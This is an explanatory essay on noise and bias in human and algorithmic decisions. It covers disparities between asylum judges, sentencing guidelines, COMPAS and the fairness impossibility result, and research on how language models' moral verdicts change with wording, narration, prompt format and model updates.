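Another source of noise for defendants and asylum seekers is which judge happens to get their case. TRAC, a research project that analyses US government records, reports in *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) that one immigration judge in San Francisco denied 1.3% of asylum claims between 2019 and 2024, while another denied 91.6%. In New York, denial rates ranged from 3.2% to 92.6%. The agency that runs the courts says each court assigns its cases at random. If so, judges in the same court should have received roughly the same mix of strong and weak claims.

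Comparing the two most extreme of San Francisco's 50 judges doesn't show how often two typical judges would disagree, though, and some judges handle specialised caseloads. Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, add that the gap between two judges' grant rates doesn't measure how often they disagree. Two judges who each grant half of their cases might agree on all, some or none of them. Auerbach and Sobel compared each judge only with colleagues holding hearings on the same day, and only in cases where the person had applied for asylum before learning who the judge was. They estimate that two eligible judges would agree on about 78% of applications filed between 2007 and 2014 in the 16 busiest courts.

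The records contain only one judge's decision per case, so this figure could be anywhere between 63% and 88% based on the records alone. Auerbach and Sobel get 78% by assuming that evidence missing from the database, such as the strength of the person's testimony, increases agreement between judges as much as the recorded facts do. They conclude that the sweeping accusation that these courts are biased is largely unsubstantiated.

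Their estimate also supports a less cheerful reading. If two judges each grant a share g of cases at random, without opening a file, they agree with probability

g² + (1 − g)².

In West Los Angeles, where 8.8% of applications succeeded, judges who granted that share blindly would agree 84% of the time. Across the 16 courts, blind agreement would be 67.5%, so 78% is modestly higher. Auerbach and Sobel also count withdrawn, abandoned and otherwise closed cases as refusals. These made up 60% of the total, so some of the agreement concerns cases in which no judge ruled on the claim. In New York, where more than half of applications were granted, they put agreement at only about 60% before allowing for unrecorded evidence. They do show that looking only at the extremes is misleading, since only six of the 20 busiest New York judges differed greatly from their colleagues.

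Criminal sentencing suggests that rules can reduce this kind of noise. Anderson, Kling and Stith found that the average sentences of two typical US federal judges with comparable caseloads differed by about 17% in 1986–87, and by about 11% in the years after federal sentencing guidelines took effect. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) compared judges within each of 30 cities and found that the average gap between the harshest and the most lenient had grown by about half by 2017. Other things changed over those decades too, but the timing is consistent with the guidelines having reduced the differences between judges. Binding rules also prevent judges from treating cases differently when they may have good reason to, as Harris County's rigid bail schedule did.

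Because no two real cases are identical, some researchers give many judges the same written case. In one such experiment, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described to UBS, 208 federal judges gave an average sentence of seven years, and two picked at random differed by four years on average. *Noise in judicial decision‐making* objects that such cases contain little detail and that the judges' answers have no consequences, so the gap in real courtrooms may be smaller.

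The most famous example of judicial noise comes from a 2011 study of Israeli parole boards. It reported that a prisoner's chances of parole depended on his place in the order of cases within a session, and many readers attributed this to the judges being hungry. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) used simulations to show that the study had overestimated the effect.

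### What a fixed formula leaves open

A predictive model such as COMPAS always gives the same score for the same inputs. The same case can still end differently, because two officials may record a defendant's answers differently, and two magistrates such as Reyes and Holt may do different things with the same score. On COMPAS's scale a 7 counts as medium risk and an 8 as high, so one doubtful answer can also change the label that the judge sees.

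A person's risk rating can depend arbitrarily on which formula a county chooses. Suppose two counties buy different tools that are each right about 65% of the time, but the first tool gives more weight to youth and the second gives more weight to past convictions. A 19-year-old with one conviction may be rated high risk in the first county and medium risk in the second, while the ratings are reversed for a 40-year-old with five convictions. Each tool rates the same case the same way every time, and the records may give no reason to prefer either. Researchers use the term "predictive multiplicity" when many models fit the same data about equally well but disagree about individuals. Counties don't notice these disagreements because each runs only the model it bought.

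A formula is also consistent partly because it uses only the recorded facts. If those facts match for two people, it gives them the same result, even if one of them has just threatened a witness and the threat isn't in the record.

### Language models and 2,939 quarrels

The operator of a language model can make it almost as repeatable as a formula by reducing the randomness in its word choice. But two accounts of the same event are different inputs, so they can still get different verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured how much verdicts vary between repeated runs and between differently worded accounts. They used 2,939 posts from early 2025 from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For each post, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B chose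 among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there isn't enough information.

For 200 of the posts, they asked each model 15 times and calculated the normalised entropy of its answers, which measures how widely they spread:

NE = −(1 / ln 5) × Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

Here pₖ is the share of answers that gave verdict k, and the sum runs over the verdicts that occurred. The result is 0 if all 15 answers match and 1 if they spread evenly over the five verdicts. Suppose a model blames the other party 12 times and no one three times. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so

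NE = (0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609) / 1.609 ≈ 0.31.

The averages ranged from 0.04 for GPT-4.1 to 0.16 for DeepSeek V3. One answer out of 15 that differs from the rest gives 0.15, so even DeepSeek V3 was fairly consistent on most posts.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also ran all the posts three times, then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite them without changing the underlying conflict. Some rewrites made a small edit, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Others told the story in the third person, or kept the first person but removed the forum's slang. Two reviewers judged that all 100 rewrites they checked preserved the conflict. The table shows how often the verdict changed. Its last two columns, on the format of the question, come from 100 unaltered posts.

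| Model | Any difference in three identical runs | Small edit | Change of narration | Reasons before verdict | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

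Small edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, probably do change a few verdicts, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the 7.5% for such edits as ordinary noise because it falls within the 4–13% range for identical runs. The figure for identical runs counts a post if any of the three verdicts differs, and when one differs, only two of the three possible pairs conflict. Two identical runs of GPT-4.1 would therefore conflict on about 2.6% of posts, well below the 7.3% that small edits produced.

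Changing the narration had a much larger effect, with 27.3% of verdicts changing in the third person and 21.3% in the plain first person. Some of these changes may be defensible. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a rewrite can subtly alter how deliberate an act seems, and they also adapted the question's wording to each format, which may itself have affected the verdicts. Still, about a quarter of verdicts is a lot to change when the facts stayed the same.

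In another set of rewrites, the narrator said something self-serving or self-critical, or reported what friends thought. These rewrites changed 10.8% of verdicts, sometimes in an unexpected direction. In one case, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one when he ended by asking whether he was in the wrong, but three blamed him when he ended by saying he didn't think he had done anything wrong.

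When posts were rewritten, verdicts that blamed no one or everyone changed about half the time, compared with 9% for verdicts that blamed only the other party. Of the changes, 58% altered whether the narrator was at fault at all. Verdicts were more likely to change for posts with higher entropy, meaning more disagreement between repeated answers. The predicted chance of a change was 15–25% at an entropy of 0.05 and 35–55% at an entropy of 0.4. A user can therefore spot many fragile verdicts by asking several times, although even a unanimous verdict may change when the post is reworded.

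Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then tested whether the format of the question changed the verdict, using 1,200 texts (the 100 unaltered posts and 1,100 rewrites). In the standard format, the model gave its verdict and then explained it. In a second format, it explained first. In a third, the instructions were the same as in the standard format but were placed in the system message, which developers use to set up a model. Any two of these formats produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time.

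That figure probably exaggerates the problem for an ordinary mix of posts, because the sample had equal numbers of the four main verdicts. Normally, 56% of posts get the steadiest verdict, which blames the other party. Each model's figures in the last two columns of the table are based on only 100 posts, so GPT-4.1's 39% could be off by nearly ten points. Even so, GPT-4.1 was clearly more sensitive than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to where its instructions were placed.

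When the researchers removed the instructions and let the models respond freely, 55% of the verdicts differed from those in the standard format. The share of verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%, as the models mostly offered support and practical advice. Another model classified these free answers into verdicts, and two people doing the same task agreed on only 66% of the answers, so some of the 55% is due to misclassification. The two people agreed 89% of the time on whether an answer blamed the narrator, which suggests that most of the fall in blame is real.

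Longer reasoning didn't make the verdicts stable. Four models built to reason before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts. Where the reasoning was visible, the models re-checked their conclusions mostly on cases where verdicts were unstable anyway.

### Which of these people share

People have also been asked to judge the same case twice. By the same two-thirds calculation, two runs of one model conflict on roughly 3–9% of the forum posts, while people reversed 14% of their ratings within about a week. The models look steadier, as they did when they and retired judges sentenced the same offenders. But the dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five deliberately set moral concerns against each other, while many of the forum posts had an easy answer. The human studies also changed names or shuffled facts between sessions, so their results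 include the effect of small edits.

People may well respond to a change of narrator too, which is one reason courts hear both sides. But no one gave these rewritten posts to people, so there is no human figure to compare with the 24.3%. Explaining before deciding is roughly like a judge drafting the reasons before settling on the result.

Moving the same instructions from one message to another can change a model's verdict, and this source of noise has no human counterpart. A judge or doctor using the finished product usually can't see it, because the developer chose the format. People have sources of noise that models lack, such as tiredness and mood, but a colleague can notice those.

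### When a new version takes over

Consistent verdicts are valuable only if they are also good. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tests consistency and validity separately. It measures consistency by reversing the order in which a model sees the options, and validity partly by whether a judgement holds up when a user presents slanted premises. Training models to argue through moral cases and reward themselves made them more decisive, but slanted premises could still sway them.

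Consistency alone can be misleading, as asylum decisions show. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges granted only 5.5% of claims in June 2026. Two judges who each granted 5.5% of claims at random would agree about 90% of the time. The courts have become more consistent by this measure, but that doesn't show that their decisions have improved.

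A court that finds a language model consistent has also learned only about the version it tested. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) gave 52 models dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. They estimated how much each feature of a group changed its chance of survival. In people's choices, being pedestrians rather than passengers raised a group's chance by about 10 percentage points. In the choices of one version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, it lowered the chance by about 70 points, and in the next version's choices, it raised the chance by about 70. Choosing between pedestrians and passengers, the old version would save the pedestrians about 15% of the time and the new one about 85%, so a test of either version alone would have shown a strong and stable preference.

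Updates didn't reliably bring models' priorities closer to people's. GPT-4's priorities hardly changed between March 2023 and January 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was closer to human preferences than Claude 3 Sonnet, but Claude 3.5 Haiku was further from them than Claude 3 Haiku. These models are all old, and their successors may differ less from one another.

Smaller changes, such as turning on extended reasoning, can also alter verdicts. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared models' answers with and without it. Extended reasoning changed 1% of moral verdicts for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Switching to another company's model is a bigger change, since the four models in the Reddit study agreed with one another on only 71% of posts on average.

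Courts change as well. TRAC counted 279 immigration judges who resigned or lost their jobs in the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, equal to 38% of those serving just before. Of 130 judges who decided cases throughout 2021–2026, three-quarters raised their denial rates, by 33 percentage points on average, though policies and caseloads also shifted. But new judges can be identified and arrive over months, whereas an update to a shared model can change verdicts overnight in every office that uses it. The offices will notice only if they rerun a fixed set of old cases and compare the verdicts.

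### One mistake in many places

Suppose each hospital wrongly turns away one in five eligible patients, and a patient can try three hospitals. If the hospitals make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three turn an eligible patient away is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If all three use one model that always gives the same answer, the chance is 20%. The total number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but with a shared model they all affect the same patients.

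Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the main results. In 2021 Kleinberg and Raghavan showed mathematically that a shared scoring tool can look like the best choice to each institution but leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would. Bommasani and colleagues then developed a measure of how often separate systems reject the same people. Such repeated rejection is a particular concern when the systems share components.

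Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much it helps to use more than one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, a second model may therefore become less likely to catch the first one's remaining mistakes.

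Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews, compared with 75% if all 20 used the same model. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been rightly rejected because they were unsuited to the job.

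Shared models also had benefits in the simulation. Applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better, because someone every firm wants can choose among the firms. Sharing also gave less of an advantage to people with time to apply everywhere. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job when the firms shared a model, but multiplied it by about seven when the firms chose at random. These benefits depend on firms competing for applicants, so they don't extend to bail or asylum, where people don't choose among several courts willing to rule in their favour.

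*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) questions how much of the agreement between models is excessive. Its estimates of this excess, or monoculture, could almost disappear depending on which models and questions the analyst included and what baseline they used for independence. For instance, a question that misleads nearly everyone will produce shared mistakes even among unrelated models. The choice of baseline doesn't change the outcome for someone every institution has turned away, but it affects the remedy. If models share mistakes because the case is difficult, a second model or a human reviewer may repeat them.

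Institutions that use the same language model won't always get the same verdict on a case, because they will probably set out their questions differently. In the Reddit study, changing only how the question was set out changed up to a third of the answers. A rejected applicant may therefore get another chance at a different institution, but because its prompt is laid out differently, not because anyone has looked at the case afresh.

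## Whether the verdict survives a change in the question

When the wording of a question pushes a language model's verdicts in one direction, it causes bias as well as noise. Suppose a model leans towards the answer "no". A parole office that always asks "Should we release this prisoner?" will get too many refusals, while an office that always asks "Should we keep this prisoner in jail?" will get too many releases.

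### Inaction and the word "no"

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. People have this bias, and *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that language models have it more strongly. The researchers gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative US sample and to four models, which *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide or report wrongdoing at work, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did. In the other nine, which set self-interest against the good of a group, the models were more altruistic than people.

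A second experiment, with 474 new participants, repeated the dilemmas in logically equivalent versions. It confirmed the omission bias and showed that the models also answered "no" too often. The news site 404 Media illustrates this second bias with someone who is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. The models tended to contradict themselves by answering "no" both when asked whether to leave the call to help and when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. Wording affected people's answers too, though much less.

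*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses 218 pairs of questions to measure how often eight models favour inaction. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to put it down humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether the driver will tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether the driver will stop them. Someone who wants to end the deer's suffering answers "yes" and then "no", while someone opposed to killing it answers "no" and then "yes". Answering "no" to both means the driver does nothing in either version, even though the friend puts the deer down only in the second.

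| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

In each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least of any model, but it often made the opposite mistake of intervening both times.

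These rates are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary mix of dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios that divided a panel of AI personas, each representing a different moral theory. The average omission rate was about 30% on these scenarios and 17% on a random sample of the full set. The test also can't separate the two biases that Cheung and colleagues found, because "no" means inaction in every question. A model biased towards the word "no" would score the same as one biased towards inaction.

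### Separating the verdict from the word

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's answers. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, developed a way to measure several of these influences separately. A yes/no answer combines a verdict (accepting or rejecting what the question proposes), a word ("yes" or "no") and a position (the option listed first or second). The usual check is to reverse the question and see whether the answer reverses too. If it doesn't, any of the three could be the cause.

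Huang starts with two questions that differ in one respect. Suppose a doctor could break a patient's confidence to prevent greater harm to others. One question asks whether the model approves of breaking the confidence, and the other asks whether it opposes it. Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports breaking the confidence when "yes" expresses support, and p₋ the probability that it does so when "no" expresses support. Then

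z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋.

Here z estimates the model's stance, from −1 (always against) to +1 (always in favour), and b measures the effect of the wording, from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"). The stance cancels in the difference, and the effect of the wording cancels in the sum if the wording raises one probability by as much as it lowers the other.

Suppose the model answers "yes" to the first question 40% of the time and "no" to the second 90% of the time. Then z = 0.4 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.3 and b = 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5. The model's answers mildly favour breaking the confidence but are strongly biased towards "no". A doctor who asked only the first question would conclude that the model's judgement was mildly against breaking it.

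Huang ran each pair with "yes" listed first and again with "no" listed first, to separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, b was −0.91 with "yes" first, and Huang's results imply −0.49 with "no" first. Half the sum of these figures, −0.70, is the bias towards the word "no", and half the difference, −0.21, is a bias towards whichever option came last.

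Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, varying which label stood for which verdict and which came first. Any remaining pull is towards the affirmative verdict itself, meaning the model tends to accept whatever the question proposes. The full test ran 1,353,104 trials on 20 dilemmas, using ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations. Every configuration showed at least one kind of pull. The table gives results for three of them, all without extended reasoning.

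| Model | Usual check | Pull towards "yes" | Pull towards the affirmative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | +0.42 |

Luna had the strongest bias of any model towards the affirmative verdict, and the bias remained when Huang used other labels. The usual check, which reverses yes/no questions, would still rank Luna among the best models and Sonnet 4.5 as the worst. In yes/no questions, a bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled out Luna's bias towards the affirmative verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a weaker version of the same pattern. A court that used only this check could approve Luna and then get biased answers from a form with lettered options.

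The main comparisons rest on 18 dilemmas, each repeated many times, so the evidence is narrower than the thousands of trials suggest. Other dilemmas might give different results, and the models may have seen these 18 in training.

The wording matters most when a model is close to undecided. Huang describes this with the equation

p± = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s)),

where θ is the model's stance, estimated from ratings on a scale, m is the push from the wording, and s is how gradually the answer changes as the stance does. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. On an evenly balanced case (θ = 0), the two wordings give 73% and 27% support. On a clear case (θ = 0.8), they give 99% and 95%. A test made up of easy questions would therefore make almost any model look steady. Gemini 3 Flash seemed fairly steady partly because only three of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it.

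Huang also had the models state their decisions in their own words, without giving them options, and used two other models to classify the answers. The classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the answers and never assigned opposite decisions to the same one. The median correlation between these decisions and the models' ratings was 0.87. So most of these models seem to have a fairly stable stance on each dilemma, which a forced yes or no can distort. Anyone using open questions still needs to ask for a decision, though, because the models in the Reddit study mostly offered support and practical advice when left to respond freely.

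### "Should" and "should not"

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) asked 16 models whether they agreed with statements about 14 dilemmas, such as "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store". The paper counted agreement with the first kind of statement, or disagreement with the second, as support for the action. The last two columns of the table apply Huang's formulas to the paper's results.

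| Models | Support with "should" | Support with "should not" | Stance (z) | Pull (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 77% | 0.01 | −0.53 |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% | −0.41 | −0.09 |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% | −0.42 | +0.16 |

The small models disagreed with about three-quarters of the statements however Elkins and Chun worded them, so their answers show almost no overall stance. The commercial models were more consistent on average, but not in every case. In the robbery dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability. The US models' support for robbing the store was 40% when the statement said he "should" do it and 98% when it said he "should not".

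Someone who disagrees with "he should not rob the store" might think the robbery is permissible, not that he should commit it. Human coders who read 198 responses found only one that took this view. But they found that 39 of the 102 responses counted as support weren't really support, and in 25 of these the model's written reasoning opposed the action. Contradictions between verdict and reasoning were much more common in the small models, so their 77% is probably a considerable overestimate. By the coders' standard, support across all the models was 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not", although opposite shifts in different models can cancel in this average.

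### Whether the choices fit a ranking

Other inconsistencies appear only when a model's answers to several questions are compared. Under transitivity, a decision maker that judges A worse than B, and B worse than C, should also judge A worse than C. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, illustrate this with three military targets of equal value. Striking A would make civilians watch soldiers die, striking B would destroy an ally's tank, and striking C would destroy a religious site. If a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no set of wrongness scores could explain its judgements, because A's score would have to be higher than itself.

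Between January and April 2026, Wasson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast. They used seven kinds of wrongdoing, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, which make 21 pairs. For each pair, the model chose which of two short descriptions was morally worse. The researchers wrote each pair at six levels of severity and presented it in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

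In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking, meaning that it gave the higher-ranked option a probability of at least 50% in every pair. Only eight sets reached 90% in every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. Wasson and colleagues also tested whether a model might be switching between several coherent rankings, but only 13 sets fitted that description.

The 36 sets are better evidence of order than they may seem. Only 5,040 of the 2²¹ possible patterns of choice rank all seven items, so a model that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a ranking only about once in 416 sets. But reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes may have been small, since swapping two neighbours counts as a change, but others were large. In one set, physical harm went from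 the worst kind of wrongdoing in Grok's ranking to the second least bad.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. These average rankings matched none of the individual sets. An invented example shows how averaging can create a ranking. Each figure is the probability that a model judges the first option worse.

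| Comparison | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B against C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| A against C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

In the first set of choices, A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. In the second set, all three comparisons are reversed. The averages still produce a consistent ranking of A, B, C. A hospital that relied on a model's average priorities could therefore be using a ranking that the model didn't follow in either set.

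All five models ran without extended reasoning, because the method uses the probabilities of the first piece of the answer. The results describe immediate answers, and reasoning might make them more or less orderly. Fitting a ranking is also only a minimum requirement for moral competence, since a process unrelated to morality could produce one.

### When the verdict ought to change

A good judge should ignore the order of two descriptions but respond to a new fact that matters. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) studies changes that might deserve a response. In one scenario, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers added a reminder of the harm the killing would prevent, a vivid description of the victims' suffering, or a close relationship, such as making the hostages the decision maker's family.

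The study covered 22 models and 302 scenarios, though not every scenario suited every change. The changes made nearly all the models more willing to break the moral rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, the reminder about consequences affected the models most. In a survey of 132 people covering 20 of the scenarios, the family relationship had the largest effect, at 12 points, followed by the vivid description at 10.5 and the reminder about consequences at 8. A model that agreed with people on the original scenarios didn't necessarily respond to the same changes as they did.

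Whether these shifts are warranted depends partly on the decision maker's role. A parent may reasonably put their own child first, but a judge whose child is involved in a case should step aside. The vivid description is harder to defend as a reason to change a verdict, because anyone who understands the scenario already knows the hostages are in danger. The reminder about consequences may correct an oversight, though a careful decision maker would have considered them anyway. Sauter and Schirmer did not test irrelevant additions, so some of the shift may come merely from adding text. Random noise alone wouldn't explain why nearly all the models moved in the same direction.

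Models can also respond too little to a change in the question, as GPT-4o mini did with the campaigns to free wrongfully and rightfully convicted prisoners. Rewarding a model only for steady answers could make this mistake worse.

Sauter and Schirmer could control how strongly Llama 3.1 8B responded to context by adjusting its internal activity as it ran. This lowered its scores on tests of general ability by one to three points. They suggest that a legal tool might need to be less sensitive to context and a personal assistant more sensitive. Someone would still have to decide which facts each tool should respond to.

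### Attempts to make verdicts steadier

The biases towards inaction and towards answering "no" may come from the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1, and Dolan reports that the chatbot version showed both biases, while the raw model and Centaur, the version trained on data from psychology experiments, did not. This is good evidence for Llama 3.1, but it may not apply to other companies' models, because those companies train them differently.

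Extended reasoning often helps. In Huang's test, it reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's pull on the usual check from −0.91 to about −0.21. Luna's score on that check barely changed, but its hidden pull towards the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22. Elkins and Chun found that Grok 4.1's support varied by up to 0.47 across four wordings without reasoning, and by up to 0.20 with it. But users can't assume that a model has reasoned just because they asked it to. At the low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 5 did no reasoning on 99% of Huang's questions.

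The kind of reasoning a model is asked to do also affects omission bias. Lee and colleagues reduced the bias by asking models to think step by step, or to state a moral principle and then apply it. Asking models to argue against their own tentative answer, or to imagine the reversed situation, increased it. They suggest that models which commit to inaction early then use the extra reasoning to justify it. Even the two helpful prompts made models choose action in both versions of a question more often, which replaced some of the old inconsistency with a new one.

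Training can make a model's answers more consistent without making them better. The self-rewarding model in *Consistency Is Not Validity* was a small Gemma 4 that researchers at Google DeepMind trained on dilemmas from classic novels. Before training, reversing the order of the options changed 14.3% of its verdicts on difficult dilemmas, and afterwards 6.6%. But when the same conflict was told from each side, the trained model sided with the narrator both times in 44% of cases, compared with 45% before training. It also accepted a user's slanted framing more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%), and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the general point in their title, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

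Someone who consults a model can check whether its verdict depends on the wording. In a bail case, they could ask whether the court should release the defendant, then whether it should detain him, list the two options in both orders, and ask for a decision in the model's own words. Asking each question in a new conversation prevents the model from repeating its earlier answer. Asking the same question several times is not enough, because Elkins and Chun found that models were no less sensitive to wording when the randomness was removed from their answers.

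If the answers conflict, the user should treat the model as undecided rather than pick the answer they prefer or take an average. If the answers agree, the wording probably didn't determine the verdict, but the answers may still be wrong or based on a one-sided account of the facts. A magistrate could ask these questions in a few minutes. An office with thousands of cases would need software that automates the questions and sends every case with conflicting answers to a person.

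## Whether people are treated differently by group

A defendant's race, like the order in which a form lists "yes" and "no", should normally not affect a verdict. Researchers test for differences in treatment either by comparing a decision maker's mistakes across groups in real records, or by changing only the person's race, sex or income in an otherwise identical case. The best-known comparison of mistakes concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending.

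### ProPublica against Northpointe

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. It treats a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending and compares that prediction with arrests over the next two years. The table gives the results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

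| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who didn't reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk label. In its reply, Northpointe (now Equivant), which owned COMPAS, relied on the last row of the table. A higher-risk label came true about equally often for both groups, so a judge had no reason to read it differently for a Black defendant. The gap in false alarms between the groups remained at a higher cut-off, which some critics thought ProPublica should have used. When ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, Black defendants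 were about three times as likely as white ones to get a false alarm.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the records, which neither side had noticed, raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This hardly affects the second and third rows of the table, because each is calculated only among people who reoffended or only among people who didn't. In the last row, the share of people labelled higher-risk who reoffended would fall from 61% to about 52% if the error rates stayed the same. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but a higher-risk COMPAS label is a weaker predictor of reoffending than either side thought.

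### Why both measures can't be equal

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that the two sides were asking for things that no imperfect tool can deliver together when groups reoffend at different rates. The proof rests on one equation:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled higher risk who reoffend, and was Northpointe's measure. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders labelled higher risk, and ProPublica's main complaint was about this rate. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders labelled low risk.

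The equation follows from counting people. The tool correctly labels a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group as higher risk. For each correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the share of the whole group wrongly labelled higher risk, and dividing by 1 − p gives the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled.

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate is 0.5 in one group and 0.4 in the other.

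| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly labelled higher risk | 325 | 260 |
| Wrongly labelled higher risk | 217 | 173 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The label is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who would not have reoffended are 1.5 times as likely to be falsely labelled in the group with the higher base rate. The tool could have a false positive rate of 29% in both groups and keep the PPV at 0.6, but it would then miss 57% of reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate, compared with 35% in the other.

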